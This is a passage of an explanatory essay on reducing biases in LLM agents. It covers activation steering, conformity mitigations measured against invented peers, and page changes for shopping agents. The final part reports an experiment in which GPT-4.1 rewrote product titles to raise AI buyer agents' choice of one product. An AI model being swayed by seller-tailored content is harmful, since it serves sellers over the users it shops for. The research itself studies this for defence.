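As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Researchers collect the activations for many pairs of prompts, one that brings out a bias and one that discourages it. The average difference between them gives a direction $v$, and the program then subtracts some of it from the activations $h$:

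$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With this technique, Huang and colleagues reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. On 25 general benchmarks, Llama's scores barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 points when they steered it away from judgement biases such as anchoring. A drop that large would rule out the method for most uses.

They also found that a simple classifier could use the activations to tell the two kinds of prompts apart 97.8% of the time, which they take as evidence that models represent biases as directions. But one kind of prompt says that a mental shortcut is reliable and the other says that it isn't, so the classifier may be detecting the instruction rather than the bias. The drop in biased answers is better evidence that the direction is related to behaviour. Their benchmark covers biases such as anchoring, option order and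 stereotypes, so it doesn't show whether steering would reduce the effect of a badge or a sales claim.

Steering a model to change one behaviour usually seems to change others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards or away from 67 behaviours and recorded how each intervention affected the others. Side effects were common, and often steering one behaviour changed another but not the reverse. Their size depended mostly on which behaviour was steered. Their direction was largely predictable from the unsteered model's activations, so a developer could check for likely damage before using a correction.

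*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with fine-tuning as ways to reduce belief bias, the tendency to accept conclusions because they are believable. Both methods worked well on logic problems in English, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.0 with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning on a measure of accuracy that subtracts points for bias. Steering scored slightly higher than fine-tuning in other widely used languages (85.4 versus 84.6) but lower in languages with little training text (65.3 versus 70.1).

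Steering sharply lowered scores on tests of factual knowledge, while scores on formal logic often held up better. This is because the meaning of the words is a distraction in a logic problem, so suppressing it helps, but a question about history can't be answered without it. Using steering to suppress a model's response to popularity might likewise improve its choice between staplers but ruin its answer to "Which of these films would most people enjoy?"

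### Resisting wrong peers and listening to right ones

The most thorough test of both the benefits and drawbacks of reducing a bias concerns conformity. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after seeing answers from several invented peers. When a model's first answer was right, the peers all gave the same wrong answer, and when it was wrong, they all gave the right one. A model's resistance is the share of right answers it kept, and its receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrected.

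The models relied more on their peers when they were less able to check an answer themselves, which is sensible. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they kept 74.9% of their right answers and corrected 59.6% of their errors. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they kept 41.1% and corrected 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, they kept 17.8% and corrected 94.3%.

The researchers then tested six changes to the prompt, four from earlier studies and two of their own. The table shows the effects on MMLU in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the other two. It shows how often the model must be right, among disagreements where either it or the unanimous group is right, for the method to do more good than harm.

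| Method | Resistance | Receptivity | Model must be right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | no minimum |

A study that used only wrong peers would have ranked Reflection first. But if peers are right as often as they are wrong, Reflection prevents almost two corrections for every right answer it saves. Anchored Reconsideration is the most informative failure, because Hussain and Nielbo designed it to avoid this trade-off. They told the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. When they plotted resistance against receptivity, the uncorrected models and the five methods that require an immediate answer all fell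 close to a single downward line.

The break-even shares are hard to reach. Suppose every model is right 75% of the time on questions with four options, errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly. If four peers agree on one answer, a fifth model gives another, and one side is right, the fifth model is right only about once in 700 cases. If the four peers all copied a single equally able model instead, the fifth model is right half the time, which is still below every break-even share in the table. The five methods do more good than harm only when the peers are less reliable than the model or are trying to mislead it. Either can happen, but a designer should have a reason to expect it before using these methods.

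Devil's Advocate adds a peer who gives a different wrong answer. This had little effect, but a peer who gave the right answer cut the share of right answers abandoned on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Dissent seems to help when it is correct, which nobody can arrange in advance. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who just stated their answer.

#### What reasoning adds

Asking the model to work through the question before answering was the only method that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, though neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Hussain and Nielbo separated the 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that depend mostly on recall. In the first group, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much in the recall subjects.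 On GPQA, where the models' reasoning often fails, and on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to work out, reasoning improved one measure at the expense of the other, as the other methods did.

The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but someone who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way from a written rule. A bigger problem is that part of the rise in receptivity probably reflects better mathematics rather than better use of peers' answers. The models had first answered without reasoning, so reasoning would have corrected some of their errors even with no peers present. The user benefits either way, but better mathematics wouldn't make an agent a better judge of its peers.

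These models reasoned because the prompt told them to. Training a model to reason may reduce the biases more. Models with such training herded less in the song markets, but they were also more capable in general, which may explain the difference. o1-mini was still less accurate when a wrong answer was famous. Reasoning also costs money and takes time, which matters when a customer is waiting.

Designers should give the agent a way to check answers without relying on other people's opinions or choices. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or calculation to work even where reasoning fails, but they haven't tested this. A shopping agent could calculate the price per sheet of toilet paper or look up a warranty, but it has no similar way to check which song somebody will like.

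### Changing what the agent sees

Shops and developers can also change the page instead of the model. Allouah and colleagues recommend such design changes because instructions didn't remove the position effects, but they didn't test any.

**Hiding counts.** A shop can hide sales figures from everyone or only from early buyers. In the earlier cascade example, followers get the better lamp 80% of the time. Hiding the figures from the first 21 buyers would leave them worse off, since each would be right only 67% of the time. But the majority of the 21 would be right 94% of the time, and everyone after them could follow it. The song-market experiments included worlds without counts, but none that revealed the counts after a delay.

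If a shop randomises the order of products on its page, no seller always gets the best position, but each buyer's agent still favours whichever product is there. A developer can do better by showing the agent the same products in several orders and taking the product it chooses most often. Trying every order of eight products would take 40,320 runs. Eight runs are enough to put each product in each position once, but that is still eight times the computation of a single run. Shuffling doesn't help with popularity. On PopMCQ, a method that corrects for the position of the answers changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.9 points when the wrong answers were famous.

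**Removing badges.** The shop can drop the badge, or the agent's developer can delete it before the page reaches the model. Deletion is simple in a text list, and software like ABxLab could do it for web pages. This would eliminate the badge's effect, but the agent would also lose any information the shop had put into it. In the made-up example, an agent in the shop with the reliable badge would fall from 74% to 60%. Replacing the badge with the reason for it, such as "2% of buyers returned this", would keep the information and let the agent judge whether it is relevant.

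**Asking for priorities.** The agent can ask what the user cares about, or the user can say so unprompted. Allouah and colleagues tested only the sentence about price, which worked because price is on the page. Asking for something durable might have the opposite effect, because durability isn't listed and the agent could rely more on the badge as its best evidence. Stating a priority the user doesn't have would also do harm, since the agents gave little weight to ratings when told to prioritize price.

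Removing badges and counts would make agents depend more on what sellers write, which sellers can tailor to the agents. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the features of one randomly chosen product in each category, a screenshot of the page and the rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. They ran 200 purchases with the old title and 200 with the new one. Average market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few made a large one. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after the rewrite moved "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front of its title. The same change gained 5.3 points with Claude and had no clear effect with Gemini.
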